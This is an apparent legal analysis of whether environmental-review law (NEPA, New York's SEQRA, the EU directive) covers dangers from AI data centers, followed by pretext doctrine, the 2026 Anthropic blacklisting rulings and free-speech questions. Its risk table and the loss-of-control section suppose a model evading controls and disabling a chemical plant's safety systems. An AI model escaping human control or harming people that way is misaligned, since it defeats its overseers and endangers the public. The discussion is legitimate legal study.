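Officials would not need a pretext if environmental law already covered the danger from an AI model. They could write in an assessment that the model might help someone make a weapon, ask the developer for evidence, and weigh the answer alongside noise and water use. If they left the danger out, opponents could sue.

The argument that the law covers this danger has four steps:

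- A public body approves a data center, which lets a company train a dangerous model there.
- The model leads to harm in the physical world, such as an epidemic.
- The harm is closely enough connected to the approval to count as an effect of the project.
- The harm is likely enough to deserve study.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the danger from an AI model counts as an environmental effect. Scholars such as Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), have used environmental assessment as a pattern for new AI laws, but that is different from claiming that existing environmental law applies. The best guide is how courts have treated similar arguments about reactors, laboratories and terrorism.

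### Harm through the physical environment

In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was shut down for refueling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered its owner to keep it closed until the agency decided whether it was safe. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that a restart would cause severe anxiety and stress-related illness nearby, and that NEPA required the NRC to study this harm. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that NEPA covers effects on health, including psychological health.

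The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It held that NEPA concerns the physical environment, and that harm to people counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in that environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

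The Court gave the example of federal rules so strict that many hospitals had to close. Patients might die for lack of care, but however severe that harm was, NEPA would not require a study of it, because no change in the physical environment would have caused it.

A resident therefore has no claim under NEPA for anxiety about superintelligence. The statute would not cover mass unemployment caused by AI either, however severe. An engineered virus is different because someone would have to release it into the physical world. The justices also stressed that studying what happens if an accident occurs is "an entirely different case" from studying people's fear of one. The NRC had already studied possible accidents at the plant.

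Supporters of a wider reading could cite Senator Henry Jackson, one of NEPA's main sponsors, who told the Senate in 1969 that the country did not intend to start actions that "endanger the continued existence or the health of mankind". That sounds like extinction risk, but the Supreme Court quoted the same speech to support its narrower reading, because Jackson went on to talk about irreparable damage to air, land and water.

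### How close must the harm be?

In Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen (2004), a federal agency wrote safety rules for Mexican trucks after the president decided to let them operate in the United States. The agency had to certify every truck that met its rules and had no power to keep the trucks out of the country. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of the extra traffic, because it could not have prevented them.

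In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, limited environmental review roughly to effects within the agency's control. According to the question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Coalition v. Eagle County Colorado* (2024), five appeals courts let an agency's review stop where its authority stopped, while two required it to study any reasonably foreseeable impact. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County* favored the approach of the five.

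Much therefore depends on which agency decides. The Army Corps of Engineers considers a broad list of public interests, including safety, when reviewing a developer's request to fill a wetland, but it would probably say it has no authority over the software a company develops nearby. The Energy Department would have more trouble saying that, because it has offered land at Oak Ridge and other nuclear sites for AI data centers, and as a landlord it can choose its tenants and write security requirements into the lease.

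Seven County also held that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", as Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) explains. It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as a separate project. A developer would say it does, because the company releases the model months after training and often from other data centers. Opponents could answer that the separate projects in Seven County were oil wells and refineries, while a trained model is what the data center was built to produce.

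The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out a gap in the ruling. Agencies don't have to study distant effects that come about through other projects, but they still seem to have to study equally distant effects that involve no other project. The commentary treats this as a mistake, but opponents of a data center could use it, because a model that escaped its developer's control might do harm without anyone building or approving anything else.

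The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* criticizes the ruling from the other side. If the government had rejected the railway, owners of oil rights could have sued over their lost business, because the law on standing (the right to bring a case) would have accepted the same chain of events. AI would produce a similar imbalance, since a developer that was denied a lease because of its model could easily show an injury, while a neighbor worried about the model would struggle to establish standing.

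An agency may choose to study the model. The American College of Environmental Lawyers notes that nothing in Seven County stops agencies from doing more than the minimum, and expects courts to defer to them if they do. The Energy Department could therefore openly include theft or misuse of a model in its assessment of a lease. It would still need authority from another statute to refuse the lease for that reason.

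### How speculative can the harm be?

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon power plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too remote from its decision, that nobody could calculate the risk, that NEPA did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets.

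In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four of the commission's reasons for not studying terrorist attacks. It held that an agency can study an unlikely disaster without putting an exact number on its probability, for example by examining likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation. The court also noted that the commission was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security while calling attacks too speculative to study.

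The same court had set a limit in No GWEN Alliance v. Aldridge (1988). Opponents of an Air Force radio network, designed to keep working in a nuclear war, argued that it would make such a war more likely and would be a target in one. The court considered both claims "remote and highly speculative" and did not require the Air Force to study them. A court might require an agency to study the risk of theft from an AI data center, which resembles the attack on the fuel store, but a claim that the data center will speed up an arms race looks more like the radio case.

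The Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before it renewed the license of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. The court said that an attack would require both a crime by an outsider and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it, and that the NRC did not control the airspace. It also criticized the Ninth Circuit for ignoring Public Citizen, and found that no other appeals court had required a study of a hypothetical terrorist attack.

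However, the Third Circuit noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility, while Oyster Creek already existed. A new AI campus would at least avoid that objection. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the two rulings as a circuit split, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether NEPA review must cover the risk of terrorism. Seven County's emphasis on deference and agency control probably supports the Third Circuit's view.

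The Mothers for Peace gained little from their victory. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment that dealt with terrorism, and the same court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011).

### Three lawsuits against new technologies

Opponents of new technologies have used NEPA since its early years. The best precedent for AI safety campaigners is Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission (1973), about breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The commission was willing to study the environmental effects of individual test facilities, but not of the whole program, because commercial breeders were still years away.

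The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered a study of the program. It reasoned that if the commission waited until breeders were ready to sell, it would already have spent so much that other options might be closed. The court said that forecasting is part of an agency's job, and that agencies cannot avoid it by calling every question about the future a "crystal ball inquiry".

The same could be said of frontier AI, where companies commit billions of dollars before anyone knows what the next model can do. But the Atomic Energy Commission ran the breeder program itself, while private companies decide which AI models to train. In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the Supreme Court held that NEPA requires a full study only once an agency has made a proposal, so courts cannot demand one just because officials are considering a program. The study did not end the breeder program. Congress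 stopped funding the main demonstration reactor in 1983, after years of argument about its cost and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler (1985), a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued over a field test of genetically modified bacteria. Certain bacteria on leaves help frost to form. Scientists at the University of California had removed the gene responsible and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants to protect them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had authority over the experiment because it funded research at the university, had approved the test.

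The appeals court in Washington kept the experiment on hold because the NIH had barely examined whether the bacteria would spread beyond the field. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and it lifted a wider order that had stopped the NIH from approving other releases. After further government review, the scientists carried out their test in 1987.

The bacteria case was easier for opponents than an AI case would be, because the NIH was approving the release of organisms that would immediately enter the physical environment. An agency that approved the release of an AI model would be closer to the NIH's position than one that approved a data center.

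In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could cause a global catastrophe. They thought its collisions could produce a small black hole, a "strangelet" that would turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter, or a runaway reaction set off by magnetic monopoles.

A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) because there was no major federal action, without deciding whether the alleged harm could happen. The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and earlier courts had found 10 percent too little to make a project a major federal action. It was also only a non-voting observer at CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. The judge added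 that Congress did not write NEPA to bring this kind of scientific debate into federal court.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 on different grounds. The decision, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), held that Wagner had no standing because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Even if it were, a US court could not prevent the feared harm, because CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court.

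Destruction of the Earth would plainly be a change in the physical environment, so the collider suit failed for other reasons. AI campaigners could better answer the objection that the danger is speculative, because some leading AI researchers take it seriously, whereas CERN's own safety group had concluded that there was no basis for concern about the collider. The funding rule would be a bigger obstacle for them. At the same 10 percent share, the government could put $2 billion into a $20 billion data center without making it a federal action, unless officials also had real control over the project.

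### An opening in New York

Most private data centers need only state and local approvals, so state definitions may matter more than NEPA's. New York's SEQRA rules define the environment as the physical conditions a project will affect, but they include human health and neighborhood character.

The rules also cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophic impacts, even those with a low probability. If information about such an impact is essential to the decision but unavailable, the environmental impact statement must summarize the credible scientific evidence and assess the impact's likelihood and consequences. The rules list an oil supertanker port, a liquefied gas facility and a hazardous waste site as examples, and exclude shopping malls, housing subdivisions and offices.

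The state wrote this list before anyone worried about AI data centers. A developer would compare its training site to an office full of computers. An opponent would group it with the gas terminals, because its worst accident could be much larger than any in an office. The opponent would still have to explain how a model trained there could foreseeably cause a physical catastrophe.

A planning board can raise the question openly when it decides what the environmental impact statement must cover. If it then wants to refuse the project, it will need substantial evidence, as the town did in the radio transmitter case.

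California law is less promising. CEQA defines the environment as the physical conditions within the area a project will affect, and a worldwide danger doesn't fit that definition well. The CEQA guidelines also let an agency stop discussing an impact if, after a thorough investigation, it finds the impact too speculative to evaluate.

### Human health and major accidents in Europe

The EU's directive on environmental assessment lists "population and human health" separately from air, water and soil. Since the 2014 amendment, an assessment must also cover the effects of a project's vulnerability to major accidents or disasters. A campaigner could argue that a stolen or uncontrolled AI model threatens human health and that losing control of it would be a major accident.

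The rest of the text points toward a narrower meaning. The directive gives water contamination and air pollution as examples of health risks. The amendment mentions floods, sea-level rise and earthquakes as disasters, and suggests that developers use existing risk studies under EU rules on dangerous substances and nuclear safety. At a data center, officials would naturally think of a battery fire or a leak from the diesel tanks.

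The EU's Court of Justice has also required a link to the environment. In Leth v. Austria, a homeowner near Vienna's airport complained that its expansion had reduced the value of her house. The court held that an assessment covers effects on property only where they are also likely to affect the environment. If the court treated health the same way, harm from an AI model would count only when it came through something like air, water or an organism, which would be close to the American rule from Three Mile Island.

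European law may extend to more remote effects. In R (Finch) v. Surrey County Council (2024), the oil-well case, the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the involvement of refineries and motorists elsewhere did not break the causal connection between the wells and the emissions from burning the oil, because everyone agreed that the oil would be burned.

Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, contrasted oil with steel, which goes into so many products that nobody could meaningfully estimate their total emissions when a steelworks applies for permission. A general-purpose AI model is more like steel than oil. People may use it to write software, translate letters or look for ways to make a poison, and a planning officer cannot know the mix of uses before training starts. The majority also said that an assessment should not include conjecture.

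In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the collider from a woman who feared that its experiments would destroy the Earth. She relied on constitutional rights, not environmental assessment law. The court held that she still had to show a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster, however great the harm she feared.

### Four harms from one data center

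Suppose the Energy Department leases land to a company for a large training site with its own gas turbines. The lease is a federal action, so NEPA applies. The table shows how the law would probably apply to four possible harms.

| Harm | Is there a physical change? | How close is it to the lease? | How speculative is it? | Must the agency study it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine smoke | Yes, in local air | Direct, because the turbines are part of the project | Officials can model it | Yes |
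| Theft of the model | Only if the thief goes on to cause one | A criminal intervenes, but the landlord can require security | The agency can study methods of attack | Possibly, in the Ninth Circuit |
| Misuse to make a pathogen | Yes, if someone releases it | A criminal user intervenes, usually far from the site | Depends on how much the model really helps | Probably not |
| Loss of control over the model | In some scenarios | No criminal is needed, but the harm may follow a later release | Experts disagree about likelihood and mechanism | Probably not |

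Turbine smoke is an ordinary environmental effect. The department can estimate how much nitrogen oxide the turbines will emit, predict where it will travel and ask for better controls. Opponents of the model can object to the smoke without any new legal theory.

Theft of a model is harder to count as an environmental effect because copying a file changes nothing in the air, soil or water. The closest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), which concerned a facility for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. After an earlier ruling by the same court, the Energy Department had studied a direct attack on the building and theft by an outsider or an insider.

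The department concluded that an outsider would gain little by targeting Livermore. More than 1,300 other laboratories operated at the same biosafety level, many with weaker security, and many of the pathogens also occur in nature. Fewer than ten Livermore employees had access to the pathogens, and an employee who stole some would have to grow more before using them. The judges accepted this reasoning and upheld the department's finding of no significant impact.

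The argument about other laboratories would not fit a frontier AI model as well. A new model may exist on only one company's computers, so a thief could not get the same thing elsewhere until a rival released something comparable. But Livermore also shows that a court may demand little. In 2008 government inspectors staged a mock attack on the laboratory's nuclear materials area and gave its guards the lowest possible rating. The department decided that this did not change its conclusions about the pathogens, and the court deferred to that decision.

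The physical change caused by a pathogen made with the model's help would be clear enough, but other people's actions come between that change and the training. The company trains the model and gives customers access, then a criminal must get past its safeguards and make and release the organism. In its Oyster Creek ruling, the Third Circuit relied partly on an earlier decision that fertilizer manufacturers were not responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which used a bomb made from their product. A developer would compare itself to those manufacturers.

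Tort law, from which the Supreme Court borrowed this idea of causation, makes an exception when someone should have expected to create an opportunity for crime. An opponent could cite tests showing that the model gives real help with biological weapons. The government's own work might also help, since the Commerce Department told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 to assess biological risks from AI, and the Ninth Circuit has criticized the NRC for preparing for attacks while calling them too remote to study. But the same court has held that taking precautions against a risk does not by itself create a duty to study it under NEPA.

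Loss of control has one legal advantage over misuse, because no outside criminal's act comes between the project and the harm. If a model under training disabled the controls of a nearby chemical plant, the event would resemble a reactor accident more than a terrorist attack. The case would be strongest if the model acted while still running on the leased site. If the company had already moved it to other data centers, the department could call its use there a separate project.

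Opponents would then have to explain how the harm might happen. Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, which Sanders quotes in his bill, shows that a serious scientist is worried, but an agency could not use it to decide what to study at this site. Evidence that similar models had evaded controls in tests would be more useful, especially if engineers could explain how the computers could cause physical damage. Even then, the department could rely on its own experts if they reasonably disagreed, and under the Livermore ruling a judge would have to accept its answer even if the opponents' experts were more convincing.

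## How do US courts treat a rule whose stated reason is not the real one?

US environmental law probably does not cover most dangers from an AI model, so an official who fears a model may be tempted to cite groundwater protection as the reason for restricting it. How a court responds depends largely on who made the decision. An agency must give its real reasons, and a judge can cancel its decision if the stated reasons were invented. A legislature has much more freedom, because courts usually uphold an otherwise valid law even if lawmakers had undisclosed reasons for passing it. Judges examine both agency decisions and laws more closely when they may violate a constitutional right such as free speech.

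A local government, such as a county board, generally acts as a legislature when it adopts a moratorium on all data centers, but more like an agency when it refuses a permit for one site.

### The census question

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a judge to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the evidence and the factors Congress told it to weigh, and explained how these led to its decision, but it need not have made the best choice. Since SEC v. Chenery (1943), courts have judged agencies on the reasons they gave at the time, so an agency's lawyers cannot defend a decision later with new reasons.

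In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court did not believe the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced the question in March 2018, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued because they expected some immigrant households to avoid the census, which could cost those states seats in Congress and federal money.

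Documents from the Commerce Department undercut Ross's explanation. He had begun trying to add the question soon after he took office in early 2017. His staff then looked for another agency to request it, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff became interested only after Ross contacted the attorney general, and Commerce officials helped write their request. The Justice Department then declined to discuss with the Census Bureau whether other data would meet its needs.

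Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the evidence before Ross could have supported adding the question. But he and four other justices sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". The department could try again with an honest explanation, but it had almost no time before printing the forms, and the government gave up on the question two weeks later.

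Roberts called this kind of inquiry a substantial intrusion into the work of another branch and said that courts should normally avoid it. Officials may take office with a policy already in mind, ask other agencies for support and have lawyers look for a legal basis. Ross went further by giving as his reason a request that his own department had arranged. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He expected opponents of other policies to make the same accusation.

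The census ruling applies to federal agencies. State courts review state agencies under state law, often by similar standards, but they do not have to follow the ruling.

### Mixed motives and internal emails

Roberts added that a court may not reject an agency's genuine reason simply because the agency also had undisclosed reasons. If an official honestly believes that an aquifer is too low, a court therefore may not reject that reason simply because the official also fears AI. Ross lost because his stated reason, voting rights, had played almost no part in his decision.

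An unstated reason is riskier for an agency if the statute excludes it. In D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe (1971), a congressman had held back money for Washington's subway to make the transportation secretary approve a bridge over the Potomac. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the secretary to decide again on the merits of the bridge alone. A developer could argue that fear of AI is likewise irrelevant under a water statute. The agency could answer that under the census ruling, political priorities do not by themselves make a decision unlawful. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the agency would have decided differently without that fear.

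The government has a heavier burden when officials may have punished someone for speaking. Under Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle (1977), a speaker must first show that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Proof of motive is usually in internal documents, which judges seldom see. They normally read only the administrative record, the file of material the agency considered, which often omits staff emails. A challenger who wants more must make a strong showing of bad faith. In the census case, the trial judge ordered the government to produce more evidence, and the parties agreed to add over 12,000 pages to the record. The Supreme Court said the judge had given the order too early, but that the new pages largely justified it.

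### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about the government's motive for blacklisting Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the new terms two days later.

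On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the label formal on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She applied the census ruling and found that the security reasons appeared to be a pretext. Her main evidence was:

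- **Timing.** An under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote the four-page justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In Biden v. Texas (2022), where the Supreme Court rejected a claim that officials had prejudged an immigration policy, they had taken six weeks to reconsider it.
- **History.** The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute.
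- **Changing reasons.** Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates.
- **Inconsistent conduct.** Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. The day after the label became formal, Michael wrote to the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

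Michael's message about the deal was outside the administrative record. Lin admitted it because the record already contained significant evidence of pretext, and she said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. A challenger with a damaging email may therefore need to find signs of bad faith in the record before a judge will consider the email.

Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not proved that it would have done the same if the company had refused the terms quietly. She distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points, because that order had a legitimate security basis and the government would have issued it anyway.

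The D.C. Circuit disagreed on the free-speech claim when it reviewed the label under the other statute. It ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the blacklisting. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric" because the same post also attacked the company's refusal to sign.

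Both judges used the order of events to infer why the government had punished Anthropic. Lin attributed the punishment to the public criticism, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. Katsas noted that Anthropic had also advocated AI safety since its founding without trouble, and attributed the punishment to the refusal. The government's concession that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said supports Lin's view, because it suggests that signing would not have removed the stated risk.

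The two statutes also differ in scope. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the statute she applied. The broader law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes this reading because it could turn an ordinary licensing restriction into a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, and she did not reach the free-speech question.

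Either ruling could still be overturned. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government said it would appeal Lin's decision, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The label under the broader law remains in force for now.

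A state water agency could not expect as much deference as the Pentagon. Judge Katsas deferred more to the military because the decision involved national security, whereas judges defer to a water agency mainly on questions such as how much water an aquifer can supply.

### Legislatures and hidden motives

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. A year earlier, Congress had made it a crime to destroy a draft card, and some members had said openly that they wanted to stop such protests. The Supreme Court upheld O'Brien's conviction in United States v. O'Brien (1968), and said that it would not strike down an otherwise constitutional law because of an alleged bad motive. It reasoned that legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that if a court struck the law down because of a few speeches, Congress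 could pass it again with more careful speeches.

The Court took the same approach to an environmental law in Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery (1981). Minnesota had banned nonreturnable plastic milk containers but allowed paper cartons. A state judge found that lawmakers had really wanted to help local dairies and the makers of wood pulp. The Supreme Court accepted the state's environmental purpose because nothing ruled it out as a goal of the law, and it rejected the claim of unequal treatment.

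Courts would normally give the same benefit of the doubt to a legislature that says it is limiting data centers to save water, even if its members mostly talked about superintelligence. Motive can matter more when courts decide whether federal law displaces a state law (preemption), because Congress may forbid states to regulate for a particular purpose.

Courts trust a stated reason less when a constitutional right is at stake. In 1987 a church of the Santería religion, which practices animal sacrifice, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida. The city council banned ritual killing, citing public health and cruelty to animals, but still allowed nearly all other killing of animals, including hunting and pest control. In Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the ordinances down. The majority inferred the city's purpose from what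 the ordinances prohibited and what they allowed. Only two justices also relied on council members' hostile remarks.

A rule that barred AI sites from using groundwater but let factories that use more water keep pumping would have a similar mismatch. The developer would still need a right comparable to the church's freedom of religion, because courts tolerate a poor fit between a rule and its stated purpose in ordinary economic regulation.

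In NRA v. Vullo (2024), New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had found that some policies the National Rifle Association endorsed were illegal. The NRA alleged that she privately offered to overlook other infractions by insurers if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, even though the violations were real. By the same reasoning, a state could not use a genuine water violation to punish an AI company for lobbying. Vullo does not address officials who fear the company's model but don't care what the company says in public.

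A court can uphold a law even if one of the reasons for it is suspect. TikTok v. Garland (2025) concerned a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a US ban. The government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly influencing what users saw. TikTok argued that the second aim targeted speech. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the evidence supported the view that Congress would have passed it for the data reason alone. A state with a real electricity shortage could similarly argue that it would have limited data centers for that reason alone.

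### Is computing power like ink and paper?

An AI company might argue that a limit on computing power is a limit on speech. Its best precedent is Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983). Minnesota exempted newspapers from its ordinary sales tax but taxed the ink and paper they used. From 1974, the first $100,000 worth of ink and paper each year was exempt, so only a few large publishers paid the tax. The Star and Tribune company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because it singled out the press and fell on a small group within it. The Court found no sign that Minnesota wanted to censor anyone, and said a challenger does not have to prove a bad motive.

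A developer would say that it needs chips and electricity to make a model, just as a publisher needs ink and paper to print a newspaper. Its engineers choose the training text and decide how the model should answer, and users receive words and pictures. The developer could add that a 50 MW threshold burdens a few large companies, as Minnesota's exemption did. Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech, would also support the developer's argument.

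The dispute over Claude has produced related arguments. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, but describes large language models as "in a sense built out of expression". Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, relies on 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites against her beliefs. On that theory, the Pentagon's demand violated the First Amendment even without any retaliation. The argument would help less against a limit on computing, because such a limit does not force a developer to create anything. But a court that accepted a model as its developer's expression would find it harder to treat training as purely industrial activity.

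Governments have good defenses against a claim of pretext. In Minneapolis Star, the Supreme Court accepted that newspapers must obey general economic rules, so needing a printing press does not exempt a publisher from pollution law. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore because people used the building for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales there, but the state had acted against prostitution rather than speech. A water limit for all large data centers is similar, since it covers a bank's computers as well as an AI developer's. Large sites also use more water and power, which gives the state a reason for a size threshold that Minnesota lacked for its tax exemption.

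Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Models also increasingly write and run software, and a law against a model that breaks into computers would target conduct.

A rule that singled out AI development, like the "at scale" test in Sanders's bill, would be easier to challenge. If a court found that the rule burdened speech, but only incidentally, it would apply the more lenient O'Brien test. The government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could restrict no more expression than that interest requires. Preventing a model from escaping human control would probably qualify as such an interest. If the government instead feared that the model would explain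 how to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the rule targeted the content of the model's answers and ask for a much stricter test.

No US court appears to have decided whether a limit on computing power burdens speech. A general rule on environmental footprint would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but a limit written only for AI training would face serious legal risk even if lawmakers were open about their purpose. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act goes further than the First Amendment clearly does. It requires state and local governments to have a compelling reason when they restrict the private use of computers in ways that infringe rights to property or free expression.

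### A water permit and emails about AI takeover

Suppose state law lets an agency refuse a well if total pumping would exceed the rate at which rain refills the aquifer. A developer asks for 1 million gallons a day to cool a training site. The agency refuses, citing only the aquifer in its letter. The developer then uses a public-records law to obtain emails in which officials discuss whether a model trained there could take over the world.

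If rain replaces 10 million gallons a day and existing users already pump 9.6 million, the calculation is simple:

9.6 + 1.0 = 10.6 million gallons a day

A court would probably uphold the refusal despite the emails, because the agency would have to refuse any applicant who wanted that much water. If existing users pump only 6 million gallons, the total would be 7 million, and a court would probably set the refusal aside even without the emails. The developer could win by showing that the agency had no substantial evidence, as the radio company did in WEOK.

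The emails matter most when the evidence could support either answer. Suppose existing users pump 9 million gallons, and the agency's hydrologist estimates that rain replaces between 9 and 11 million. Granting the permit would bring total pumping to 10 million, the middle of the range. A judge who applied the approach of the census case would then look at facts like these:

| Evidence | Saves the refusal | Sinks the refusal |
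|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The hydrologist advised against the well before anyone mentioned AI | The director decided to refuse before anyone studied the aquifer |
| Who wrote the emails | Junior staff with no part in the decision | The director who signed the refusal |
| What the emails discuss | The water shortage as well as AI | How to find a water-related reason to stop the model |
| Other applicants | The agency refused a bottling plant that wanted as much water | It gave the bottling plant a permit the same month |
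| Alternatives | It offered a permit for a design that recirculates water | It refused that design too, though the design needed almost no water |
| Later explanations | Its lawyers defend the reason in the letter | Its lawyers abandon the aquifer and give a new reason |

An instruction from the director to find a water-related reason would be the most damaging fact, because it would resemble the search for a request in the census case. The developer could also point to the bottling plant to bring a constitutional claim of unequal treatment. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), a village demanded a wider strip of land from one homeowner than from her neighbors before it would connect her to the water supply. The Supreme Court held that a single person can bring such a claim if the government had no rational basis for the difference in treatment.

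A refusal would be easier to defend if the director had written in one email that the aquifer was near its limit and in another that AI might kill everyone. The water reason would be genuine, and the census ruling allows officials to have other motives. But if the director had described the hydrological evidence as evenly balanced and refused because of AI, the developer could argue that the water statute did not allow concerns about AI to decide the case.

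Acting out of anger at the company's public statements would hurt the agency's case more than acting out of fear of the company's AI model. If the emails contained calls to punish the developer for campaigning against AI regulation, the agency would have to prove that it would have refused the well anyway. That would be difficult because the hydrologist's estimate covered a wide range.

A developer who proved pretext would usually get a new decision rather than permission to drill a well. The agency could refuse again if a better study of the aquifer showed a shortage.

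## Could a safety motive void a state's data-center law?

Motive matters more when Congress has reserved a subject for federal regulators. Federal law then displaces state law on that subject, and a state that disagrees may pursue the same goal by regulating something it still controls. Several federal proposals would reserve the development of AI models for the federal government, and some would leave decisions about data-center sites to the states. If Congress adopted such a proposal, a developer could argue that a state's moratorium on data centers was really a rule about AI safety.

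Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government regulates the radiation safety of reactors, while states decide whether they need a power plant, what its electricity may cost and where it can be built. In 1959 Congress specified that one section of the Act does not limit states' authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A court may therefore have to consider why a state passed a law as well as what the law does. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011) explains that a state law is invalid if it rests on concerns about radiation safety or has a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building and running reactors.

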